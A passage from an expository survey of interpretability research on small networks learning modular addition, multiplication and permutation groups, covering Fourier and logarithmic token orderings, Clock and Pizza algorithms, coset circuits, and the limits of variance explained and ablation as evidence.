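$$\hat\chi(k)=\overline{\chi(k)}\sum_{b=1}^{6}\chi(b)\,e^{-2\pi i b/7}=\overline{\chi(k)}\,\hat\chi(1),$$

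where the bar reverses the sign of the angle. Since χ(k) has magnitude 1, all six frequencies have the same magnitude as the first.

The same reasoning works for every odd prime p and every wave over the logarithms except the constant one. The transform multiplies the sum of squares by p, which gives a total of p(p − 1). Frequency zero contributes nothing because the wave's values cancel over full cycles. The other p − 1 frequencies share the total equally, so each has magnitude √p. The plot in the ordinary order is therefore flat across the nonzero frequencies, even though the same wave gives one sharp peak in logarithmic order. Mathematicians call the transform's values here Gauss sums.

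Real networks store real numbers, so a cosine and a sine over the logarithms would occupy separate rows of the embedding. Neither is flat alone, but an equal pair is:

| Magnitude in the ordinary order | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine over the logarithms | 1.023 | 1.602 | 2.624 |
| Sine over the logarithms | 2.440 | 2.106 | 0.334 |
| Both combined (root of the sum of squares) | 2.646 | 2.646 | 2.646 |

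Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat these values in reverse. The combination is flat because the cosine C and the sine S make up χ = C + iS and its mirror image C − iS, which both have magnitude √p at every non-zero frequency:

$$|\hat C(k)|^2+|\hat S(k)|^2=\tfrac12\big(|\hat\chi(k)|^2+|\hat{\bar\chi}(k)|^2\big)=p.$$

A Fourier plot of an embedding usually combines all its rows. If the rows contain waves that start at many different points in their cycle, the cosines and sines have roughly equal weight overall, and the plot is nearly flat. A flat plot is therefore not evidence that the embedding lacks structure.

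### Flat plots from trained transformers

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that in networks trained on multiplication, the embedding and the neuron-to-logit map appear to use all frequencies equally, with a bias towards cosines. The paper treats this as a real difference from addition, but does not claim to fully explain how the networks multiply.

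The bias toward cosines may arise because these networks' frequencies over the logarithms are mostly even, though this remains a conjecture. The logarithm of −1 is (p − 1)/2, so a wave over the logarithms with an even frequency has the same value at a and −a. Of the sines and cosines over the ordinary order, only the cosines have that symmetry, so mostly even frequencies would produce the bias.

In the same paper's transfer experiments, a transformer that had already grokked addition could then grok multiplication, but training on multiplication failed with an embedding taken from addition or subtraction. This would make sense if addition and multiplication shared much of their computation but differed in how the tokens map onto circles.

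Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design and settings as Nanda's to multiply the non-zero numbers modulo 113. With the tokens in ordinary order, the embedding's spectrum had a Gini coefficient of 0.07. A table of random numbers of the same size would score about 0.03, so the plot gives little reason to suspect any structure. Reordering the tokens by their logarithms to base 3 raised the coefficient to 0.58 and revealed four peaks, at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. (Nguyen's ordinary transform uses waves of period 112 instead of 113, so the Gauss-sum identity describes it only approximately.)

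The neurons' spectra changed just as much. In logarithmic order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their Fourier energy at a single frequency, while none did in the ordinary order. Nguyen also found sparse spectra for ten different primes, but reports the mechanism in only about 80 per cent of training runs from different starting weights at p = 113. The paper doesn't describe what the other runs learned and includes no ablations, so its evidence for the basis is stronger than its evidence for the algorithm.

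The logarithmic order comes from the multiplication table, without any fitting to the weights, and changing the generator only moves the peaks. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) provides a control showing that the reordering helps only when it suits the task. In a network trained on multiplication modulo 97, the three leading training directions spread weakly over frequencies 5, 19 and 38 in the ordinary order. In logarithmic order, all three moved to frequency 29, and their concentration rose 2.7-fold on average. For a network trained on addition, switching to logarithmic order reduced the concentration to 20–30% of its earlier value.

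### Hidden stripes in kernel machines

Two years before Nguyen's paper, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, had already found the same hidden order in a different kind of learning system. A kernel machine predicts the answer to a new input from its similarity to the training examples. It normally measures similarity in a fixed way, but the researchers used a version, the Recursive Feature Machine, that adjusts the measure in repeated rounds:

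1. It fits the training data exactly.

2. It computes how strongly the fitted function responds to changes in the inputs, averaged over the training examples. The result is a matrix that shows which combinations of inputs matter.

3. It uses this feature matrix to redefine similarity, then starts again.

With p = 61, the machine fitted its training data perfectly from the first round, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising sharply to 100 per cent. It learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

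For addition, the part of the feature matrix that connects a with b has diagonal stripes that wrap around at the edges, because each entry depends only on the sum or the difference of its row and column numbers, modulo 61. Such a matrix performs a convolution, possibly with one list reversed, so the stripes are closely related to the Fourier pattern. For multiplication, the matrix had no visible pattern until the researchers sorted its rows and columns by their discrete logarithm to base 2, which revealed the same stripes. They proved that using any other generator as the base would also have revealed them. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on the same tasks, gave the same result.

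The researchers then tested whether the stripes mattered for learning. They generated random striped matrices and used them to transform the inputs before training. For multiplication, they put the stripes in logarithmic order. Ordinary kernel machines, which cannot adjust their measure of similarity, could then learn both addition and multiplication. Neural networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the table reached perfect accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs on the untransformed ones. These results would be hard to explain if the stripes were only an effect of how the researchers had sorted the matrix.

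Without the right order, an analyst loses the only one of Mallinar and colleagues' two measures of progress that can be computed during training. This measure, the deviation from perfect stripes, improves steadily while test accuracy is still near zero, but for multiplication it works only after the tokens are sorted by their logarithms. The other measure compares the feature matrix at each round with the final one, so it needs no order but can't be computed until training is over. Mallinar and colleagues call the group theory behind the reordering "far from obvious a priori" and suggest that similar structure elsewhere may go unnoticed for lack of a comparable insight.

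### What remains visible in the wrong order

Putting the tokens in the wrong order hides the peaks and stripes, but some traces of the structure survive. For example, reordering does not change how many dimensions the embedding occupies. Nguyen measured an effective rank of 10.3, out of a possible 112, and an analyst who knew nothing about the tokens could have measured the same number. The tokens also keep their positions on the network's circles whatever order the analyst lists them in, so it may be possible to recover the correct order from the weights.

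Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how much of the Fourier pattern an unsuitable order hides in 60 two-layer transformers trained to multiply modulo 59, 97 or 113. Throughout training, Sivasankar averaged each hidden unit's activation over all inputs with the same product, arranged the averages in logarithmic order, ordinary order and 20 random orders, and scored how many units shared the same strongest frequency in each order. The score is about 0 at chance and 1 if all units agree.

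In all 60 networks, the score reached 0.5 first with the tokens in logarithmic order. This threshold somewhat favours that order, because untrained networks already score higher in it. When Sivasankar instead required the same rise from each order's starting level, the logarithmic order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime.

With the tokens in the ordinary order, the score still reached 0.5 in 58 of the 60 networks, so the ordinary order usually delayed detection without preventing it. For p = 97, the score crossed the threshold an average of 1,745 steps before the network generalised when the tokens were ordered by logarithm, but 789 steps afterwards in the ordinary order. An analyst who used only the ordinary order would wrongly conclude that the structure formed after the network had learned to generalise.

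A synthetic example explains why the ordinary order still gives a partial signal. Sivasankar built a layer in which every unit followed the same wave over the logarithms modulo 97, each starting at a random point in its cycle. The layer scored 1.00 in logarithmic order, with a median of 0.35 in ordinary order and 0.40 in random orders. Scrambling the tokens makes the waves unrecognizable, but they all still lie in one two-dimensional space, and the score partly reflects this shared structure. An analyst who saw such a signal would have reason to look for a better order, but couldn't identify it from the score alone.

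### From reordering to prediction

Knowing the group behind a task can help predict when a model will fail, as well as make a plot readable. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) used it to make such a prediction for a Recursive Feature Machine. They began with the changes to a pair (a,b) that leave its sum modulo p unchanged. One can add k to a and subtract it from b, giving (a + k, b − k), or swap the two numbers as well, giving (b − k, a + k). They call the second kind reflections. Exactly one reflection leaves any given pair unchanged. Plain swapping, for example, leaves only pairs of the form (a,a) unchanged.

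For p = 61, they withheld the 61 pairs of this form and trained the machine on the other 3,660, more than 98 per cent of the table. It got every withheld pair wrong. With one version of the machine, removing a single random pair from the training data raised the accuracy to 98 per cent. With another version, they had to remove 200 random pairs to reach 91 per cent. Removing pairs together with their mirror images did not help, however many they removed.

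The feature matrix suggests why. In the original split, every training pair (a,b) had its mirror image (b,a) in the training data. The machine learned little beyond this swap, and its matrix had stripes only for the swap and for leaving the pair unchanged. It could answer an unseen pair only if the mirror image was in the training data, which is impossible for (a,a) because it is its own mirror image. The task was still ordinary addition, so the choice of training data would have misled an analyst who expected the full set of stripes, even with the tokens in the right order.

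Tomàs and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the machine a starting matrix that encoded a single reflection, then training it on a random half of the table for p = 29. They predicted that it would answer an unseen pair correctly only if that pair's mirror image was in the training set. The prediction matched the results for every entry in the table.

This comes closer to what Baker had asked of Becker-Kahn, since the theory predicts which answers will be right. But the researchers knew the task and its symmetries beforehand, and they made the prediction for a kernel machine, not a neural network. They do not prove that generalisation returns because the symmetry is broken, and they found that a different starting matrix can also restore generalisation without changing the data. They also point out that most datasets are not like modular arithmetic, where a symmetry connects any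 two examples with the same answer. Handwritten digit recognition, for example, may have no meaningful symmetry group from which to derive an order.

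## Different algorithms found in the same mathematical setting

After listing the tokens in the right order and writing the weights in the Fourier basis, an analyst still has to find out how the network computes with the resulting waves. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network used an algorithm called the Clock. Other researchers then found the same circles in a network that used a different algorithm. Two teams also trained the same kind of network to combine permutations and published conflicting accounts of the algorithm it learned.

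### An anomaly in a network with constant attention

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like Nanda's model. They fixed the other's attention so that it weighted both embeddings equally for every input. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, with token a at E_a = (cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a)), where w_k = 2πk/p as before. An analyst who looked only at the embeddings would have concluded that both networks used the same algorithm.

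The Clock algorithm has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. Ordinary attention can help with this, but constant attention cannot, so the researchers checked whether the second network, which used constant attention, still behaved like a Clock.

*The Clock and the Pizza* first looked at gradients, which measure how fast a logit changes as an embedding changes slightly. For a Clock with one circle, the gradient of the logit for c with respect to E_a is (cos(w_k(c−b)), sin(w_k(c−b))). The gradient with respect to E_b has a in place of b, so the two point in different directions unless a = b. In the constant-attention network, the two gradients were almost identical. The architecture makes this nearly inevitable, since the later layers receive little except the sum of the two embeddings.

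The researchers also arranged the logits of the correct answers in a grid, with a row for each a − b and a column for each a + b. An ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, because cos(w_k(a+b−c)) is 1 whenever c = a + b. In the constant-attention network, the logits were roughly equal within each row but differed between rows. They therefore depended on how far apart the two numbers were, which the Clock does not explain.

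### The Pizza algorithm

If a network can only average the two embeddings, trigonometry gives

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

On a clock face, for example, the midpoint between 2 and 3 lies in the direction of 2½ from the centre. The midpoint between 1 and 4 lies in the same direction, nearer the centre. Both pairs add up to 5. On a clock, so do 6 and 11, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8½. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza.

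The direction of the midpoint gives half the sum, but only up to half a turn. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because half a turn becomes a full one. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values can do the doubling. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t at every angle, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The last step is the same as in the Clock, so the logits differ by one factor:

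$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint between the two numbers. On the clock face it is 0.97 for 2 and 3, 0.26 for 6 and 11, and zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal.

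To test the Pizza formula, the researchers reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and the network failed completely at particular values of a − b, as the formula's extra factor predicts. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the remaining logits, and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, that 75 per cent would look like a reasonable fit. But the Clock formula explains 8/π², or 81 per cent, of even an exact Pizza table, because |cos| averages 2/π and its square averages ½. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reported the same figure for its artificial tables.

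### Sorting networks into Clocks and Pizzas

Zhong and colleagues turned their two observations into measures. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients over a set S of triples (a,b,c), and distance irrelevance compares the spread of the correct logits L within rows of equal a − b with their overall spread:

$$s_g=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\Big(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\Big),\qquad q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_d \text{std}_i(L_{i,i+d})}{\text{std}_{i,j}(L_{i,j})}.$$

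| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The researchers take low distance irrelevance to indicate a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. An ideal Clock would average zero on gradient symmetricity, because its two gradients have a similarity of cos(w_k(a−b)). The network with ordinary attention does not average zero, so it is only roughly a Clock.

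They then trained transformers with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with a lot learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. The researchers suggest this is because widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. Networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

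This sorting leaves out most of the networks, because only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers counted as circular. The test for circularity is strict. It requires the four leading directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves in the ordinary token order. Some of the excluded networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the paper does not explain their algorithms. Networks without attention do not always learn the Pizza algorithm either. One-layer networks that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them had a very high distance irrelevance and were more often non-circular.

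### Numerical integration in the MLP

The absolute-value circuit shows that ReLU neurons can double an angle. Zhong and colleagues note that their trained networks used a more complicated version, for which they did not derive a compact formula. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found the missing pattern in the phases, the points in the cycle where each neuron's waves start.

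Almost every neuron in their constant-attention transformers has the same main frequency in its input and output. If its input wave has phase φ, its output wave has phase 2φ. For frequency 12 in the network they studied most closely, this rule fits with an R² above 0.99. The phases cover the whole circle, though the gaps between them vary almost as much as gaps between randomly scattered points.

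With many neurons, the sum over phases approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(w_kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

To see why, write θ for the angle inside the ReLU. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w_k(a+b−c)). The part containing sin 2θ integrates to zero by symmetry, which leaves cos(w_k(a+b−c)) multiplied by

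$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos2\theta\,d\theta=\frac23.$$

Cutting off the negative half of a wave creates a component at twice the frequency, and the doubled output phases pick out that component. Each neuron adds one rectangle to the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues found the pattern in 150 more transformers and proved an error bound that supports it.

This fills in a step of the Pizza without changing the algorithm. The two papers differ over another feature of these networks. Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle has a companion on which the angle between successive numbers is twice as large, so that opposite numbers on the main circle coincide on the companion. The companion's midpoint contributes to the output with a minus sign. The factor in front of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) becomes |cos u| − λ cos 2u, where u = w_k(a−b)/2 and λ is the companion's strength. The companion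 therefore helps most where the main circle's term, |cos u|, is zero. Zhong and colleagues thought the companions were mostly left over from training, because the main circles alone could reach 99.7 per cent accuracy.

Yip and colleagues give the companions a larger role. They had noticed that the logits of supposed Pizza networks could be closer to the Clock's formula, and they attribute this to the doubled frequencies. The Fourier series of the extra factor shows how well this can work:

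$$|\cos u|=\frac2\pi+\frac4{3\pi}\cos2u-\frac4{15\pi}\cos4u+\dots$$

A companion with λ = 4/(3π) cancels the largest varying term. The Clock formula then explains about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of a network that only averages its inputs. The two assessments are compatible, since a companion can reshape the logits while adding little to the accuracy. But the calculation weakens any identification of the algorithm based on logits alone. This includes using a low distance irrelevance score to identify Pizzas, because a Pizza with strong companions would not have a low score.

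### A majority vote among neurons

He and colleagues found the same doubled phases in their simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. They trained 512 neurons on the whole addition table for p = 23, and the neurons together used all 11 possible frequencies. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly and the neurons had nearly equal strength.

Their theory replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes the contribution of a single neuron easy to write down. For inputs x and y, a neuron with phase φ adds this to the logit for z:

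$$2\cos^2\!\frac{w_k(x-y)}2\Big[\tfrac12\cos(w_k(x+y-z))+\cos(w_kz+2\varphi)+\tfrac12\cos(w_k(x+y+z)+4\varphi)\Big].$$

Only the first term in the brackets favours the correct answer, and it is the same for every neuron of that frequency. The other two terms depend on φ, so they cancel across neurons when the phases are evenly spread. He et al. describe this as a majority vote, in which adding up the outputs of many unreliable neurons gives a reliable total.

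They call the result a flawed indicator function. (An indicator function would be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others.) One can find the flaw by expanding the remaining signal:

$$\tfrac12\cos(w_k(x+y-z))+\tfrac14\cos(w_k(2x-z))+\tfrac14\cos(w_k(2y-z)).$$

For 4 + 9, adding this over all 11 frequencies gives a score of 5.25 to the correct answer, 13. The wrong answers 8 and 18, which are twice the inputs, get about 2.4, and every other answer gets −0.5. The network still chooses correctly, but the simple Clock formula gives no reason to expect 8 and 18 to score higher than the other wrong answers. The factor cos²(w_k(x−y)/2) is the square of the Pizza's extra factor, so this network is closely related to the Pizza.

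### One abstract algorithm for modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, a set of equally spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

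A prime modulus has no factors besides 1 and itself, so the researchers define approximate cosets. For p = 113, numbers that differ by 8 lie close together on the circle for frequency 14, so a neuron with this frequency responds in nearly the same way to c, c ± 8, c ± 16 and so on. At frequency 35, the neighbours of c are c ± 42. The correct answer is in the favoured set at every frequency, while a wrong answer is usually missing from at least one of these sets.

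McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. By their formula, when p = 113, four random frequencies give the correct answer a margin of more than 0.4 over every other answer with probability at least one half. The number of frequencies in their trained Clocks, Pizzas and multilayer perceptrons also grew roughly logarithmically. After they renumbered the tokens so that every neuron had frequency 1, neurons from the three kinds of network received very similar waves as input.

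McCracken and colleagues found that one-hidden-layer networks with one-hot inputs use every frequency, and that adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number. This difference in architecture explains why He and colleagues' network used every frequency while others used fewer.

McCracken and colleagues disagree with Zhong and colleagues about what counts as an algorithm. McCracken's group compares its template to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of points that programmers can implement with different data structures. The template explains why a few frequencies single out one answer, and a network that had memorised the table would contradict it. The distinction between Clock and Pizza is still useful for predicting errors because, unlike the template, it shows which sums will be difficult for a network once it has only one circle left.

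If the Clock interpretation delayed the discovery of other algorithms, the delay was short. Nanda and colleagues had concluded that all their generalising networks with weight decay used some variation of the Clock, but they had not made the attention constant. Zhong and colleagues did so and published in the same year. The Clock was also a reasonable description of the network it came from. Correcting the broader conclusion required no new basis, because the gradient test does not use one and the grid of logits needs only the token order. The ReLU step took longer to explain, probably because researchers could describe the MLP's inputs and outputs, and run successful ablations, without knowing what happened inside it.

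### Six permutations as matrices and as cosets

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The integers modulo p form a group under addition, and the permutations, or rearrangements, of a fixed number of objects also form a group. The order in which two permutations are applied can change the result. Here, ab means "apply b, then a", and (2 3 1) is the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The permutations of n objects form the group Sₙ, so S₃ has 6 elements, S₅ has 120 and S₆ has 720.

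A group representation assigns each element a matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled 1, 2 and 3, each permutation in S₃ is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. A simpler representation, the sign, is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. Representations that cannot be split into smaller ones are called irreducible, and they have the same role as frequencies in modular addition.

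| Permutation | Sign | Trace of the 2 × 2 matrix | Where 1 goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 2 3) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1 3 2) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2 1 3) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (2 3 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (3 2 1) | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| (3 1 2) | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is largest for the identity, (1 2 3). The last column shows cosets. The two permutations that leave 1 in place form a subgroup, and its cosets are the three pairs that send 1 to the same number. Grouping the permutations by which number they send to 1 gives cosets of the other kind. (Mathematicians call the two kinds left and right cosets.)

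### The algorithm built on group representations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The product inside the trace is the identity matrix when c = ab, so the correct answer gets the highest score. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

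The idea for the algorithm seems to have come from mathematics. In the acknowledgements, the researchers trace the project to a party where Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw that representation theory applied to S₅, and they credit Marks with the core idea. Nanda, by contrast, says he found the Clock while working through the weights.

To test the algorithm, they trained a network with 128 hidden neurons on 40 per cent of the multiplication table of S₅. Its embeddings used 17 of 120 possible directions, exactly those of two irreducible representations, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation. The standard representation is the counterpart of the triangle for five objects. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the standard representation of ab from the neurons raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.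 Replacing the neurons with the ideal matrix entries lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

This evidence looks much like the evidence for the Clock, but it does not fully explain how the network multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how four ReLU neurons can multiply two signs, and expected the multiplication of larger matrices to work similarly. In the neurons assigned to the standard representation, the matrix of the product accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance, while the separate matrices of a and b accounted for 76.7 per cent. None of the three accounted for the rest.

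Two other observations were hard to explain. Across 50 training runs, networks learned the standard representation more often than a variant with the signs of the odd permutations reversed, although both have four dimensions and the variant performs better for the same total weight. When the researchers plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the points clustered by cosets of a subgroup with 12 elements. They wrote that it was difficult to tell whether the clusters meant anything, because the plotting method involves chance.

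### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment for S₅ and extended it to many networks trained on S₅ and S₆. They too noticed early on that the neurons concentrated on particular representations. They changed their interpretation after plotting a histogram of one neuron's inputs before ReLU. The inputs took only a few distinct values, and each value corresponded to one coset of a 20-element subgroup.

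For each neuron they then searched all 156 subgroups of S₅, or all 1,455 of S₆, for the one whose cosets best matched its values. Their measure adds up the variance within each coset and divides by the overall variance:

$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\text{Var}[f|_{gH}]}{\text{Var}[f]}.$$

It was below 1 for more than 99.2 per cent of neurons in 228 networks, and mostly below 10⁻⁶. Matches this close would not come from searching many subgroups alone, although such a search will always turn up some good matches.

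A small example in S₃ shows how such a neuron works. Suppose it has to detect whether the product ab sends 1 to 3, which happens exactly when b sends 1 to the number that a sends to 3. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are given the values 2, 0 and −2. The left input is the value of the number that a sends to 3, and the right input is minus the value of the number b sends 1 to. If a = (1 3 2) and b = (2 1 3), both numbers are 2, so the inputs sum to 0 and the product sends 1 to 3. If a = (3 1 2) and b is the same, the inputs sum to 2 and the product doesn't send 1 to 3.

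A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative, but a second neuron with all signs reversed is active for those sums. Active neurons are evidence against an answer. For S₅, the answers to 25 questions of the form "does the product send j to i?" identify every permutation, and other subgroups give similar sets of questions.

Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks store or multiply matrices, apart from the one-number sign representation. They explained that the logits match the traces because they count how many cosets the correct answer and a candidate answer share. This can be checked in the table for S₃, where the trace of each 2 × 2 matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. Counting the places where two permutations agree therefore gives the same logits, up to a constant, as multiplying matrices and taking the trace, so no analysis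 of the logits could distinguish the two algorithms.

They also intervened in the S₅ networks. Swapping the left and right embeddings lowered accuracy to 1 per cent. Reversing the sign of one side's inputs lowered it to zero, but reversing both left it unchanged. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. These results are consistent with neurons that test whether two inputs cancel.

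### The corners of a triangle

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argue that both accounts described real properties of the neurons but did not explain how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step unexplained. Stander and colleagues had not said which values the cosets should receive or what the network's bias does, and had said only that the output weights should be lower for answers in the detected coset.

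The missing structure is a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only exchange with one another. For S₃ these are the triangle's corners b₁, b₂ and b₃, and for the standard representation of S₅ they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron belongs to a pair of such vectors, b and b′, and that all the neurons in a set share another vector, **a**. For inputs x and y and candidate answer z, the weights are

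$$\text{left: } b^{T}\rho(x)\mathbf a,\qquad \text{right: } -\mathbf a^{T}\rho(y)b',\qquad \text{output: } -b^{T}\rho(z)b'.$$

The left weight depends only on which corner x moves to b, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. It is also a combination of the matrix entries of one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of weights has both properties exactly when it has this form.

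The example of S₃ shows why the circuit works. The network's scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so it is enough to check the case where both inputs, and therefore the correct answer, are the identity. If the products of **a** with the three corners are 1, 0 and −1, the neuron for corners i and j receives the value of i minus the value of j. Three neurons fire, with activations 1, 2 and 1. Each subtracts its activation from the score of every answer that sends j to i and adds half of it to the score of every other answer. The identity moves no corner, so it receives half of the total activation, a score of 2. Every other permutation loses points because it sends at least one corner to a corner with a higher value. Two of these permutations score 0.5 and the other three score −1.

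These scores correlate at 0.89 with the traces in the table, although the circuit never multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y). An analyst who expected matrix multiplication would have seen the correlation as support for that interpretation.

The account also explains why networks tend to learn the standard representation. The smallest set of exchangeable vectors for this representation has 5 members, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The variant with reversed signs needs at least 10 vectors, and therefore at least 100 of the 128 neurons in the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues had compared the dimensions of the representations, but the number of vectors turned out to matter more.

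Expectation probably delayed the correction here. Chughtai and colleagues had the coset clusters in their own plots, but their tests measured how much of the network the expected matrices explained, and the matrices explained a great deal of it. The representation basis made the weights sparse, but it also hid the few distinct values that Stander and colleagues saw in the raw inputs. Stander and colleagues' interventions were not decisive either. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and got results in the same direction.

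Wu and colleagues tried to derive guarantees of accuracy from their account, but failed for about half of their 100 S₅ networks. In some of these, the vector **a** varied from neuron to neuron, and those networks had a higher loss and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors had no corresponding neuron, and Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum as Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral. All the networks they examined, including the ones they could not explain, had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported.

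## Checking an explanation without trusting where it came from

Nanda started from a repeating pattern in the weights, while Chughtai and colleagues started from representation theory. Arguably, neither starting point matters, because a hypothesis can come from a textbook, a hunch or an automatic search as long as it then has to pass a test that a false hypothesis would fail. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes one such test, a mathematical proof about the network's performance, as suitable for any explanation that researchers found by other means.

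The reply is sound, but it relies entirely on the test. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that four lines of evidence verified their understanding of a network that combines permutations. Wu and colleagues later explained many such networks with a circuit that doesn't use the matrix multiplication in the earlier explanation.

### What variance explained and ablation can miss

Variance explained is the share of the variation in a set of numbers that a formula reproduces. A low share rules the formula out as a full description of those numbers, but a high share is weaker evidence because rival formulas often reproduce some of the same variation. Yip and colleagues fitted both known formulas to the logits of a network with constant attention, which had learned the Pizza algorithm. The Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance and the Pizza formula 86 per cent, so an analyst who went by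 the better fit would have chosen the wrong algorithm. When they looked only at the part of the logits that comes from the absolute value in ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the Clock formula 85 per cent. But an analyst has to understand much of the mechanism before thinking to isolate that part.

Variance explained is also a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose a network adding modulo 113 used only frequency 14, so that the correct answer had a logit of 1 and answers off by 8 had logits of 0.998. Lowering every correct logit by 0.003 would make every answer wrong, but the cosine formula would still explain more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in the logits.

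Ablation can show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, for example when removing a supposedly irrelevant component ruins the network's performance. A result that fits the explanation is weaker evidence. Removing the ten directions from Nanda's output weights showed that the network needed them, but it would also have needed them if it had combined its waves by some other formula. The result of an ablation can also depend on whether the analyst replaces the component with zeros, its average or its value on another input.

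Wu and colleagues find Stander and colleagues' interventions indecisive and conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. They add that interventions do not measure how much an explanation simplifies the network. An explanation that listed every weight would pass any ablation test, because it would leave out nothing for the test to remove.

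### Proving a bound on accuracy from the weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers interpret the head as attending most to the largest number and copying it. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it attracts, relative to the others, by about 3.4.

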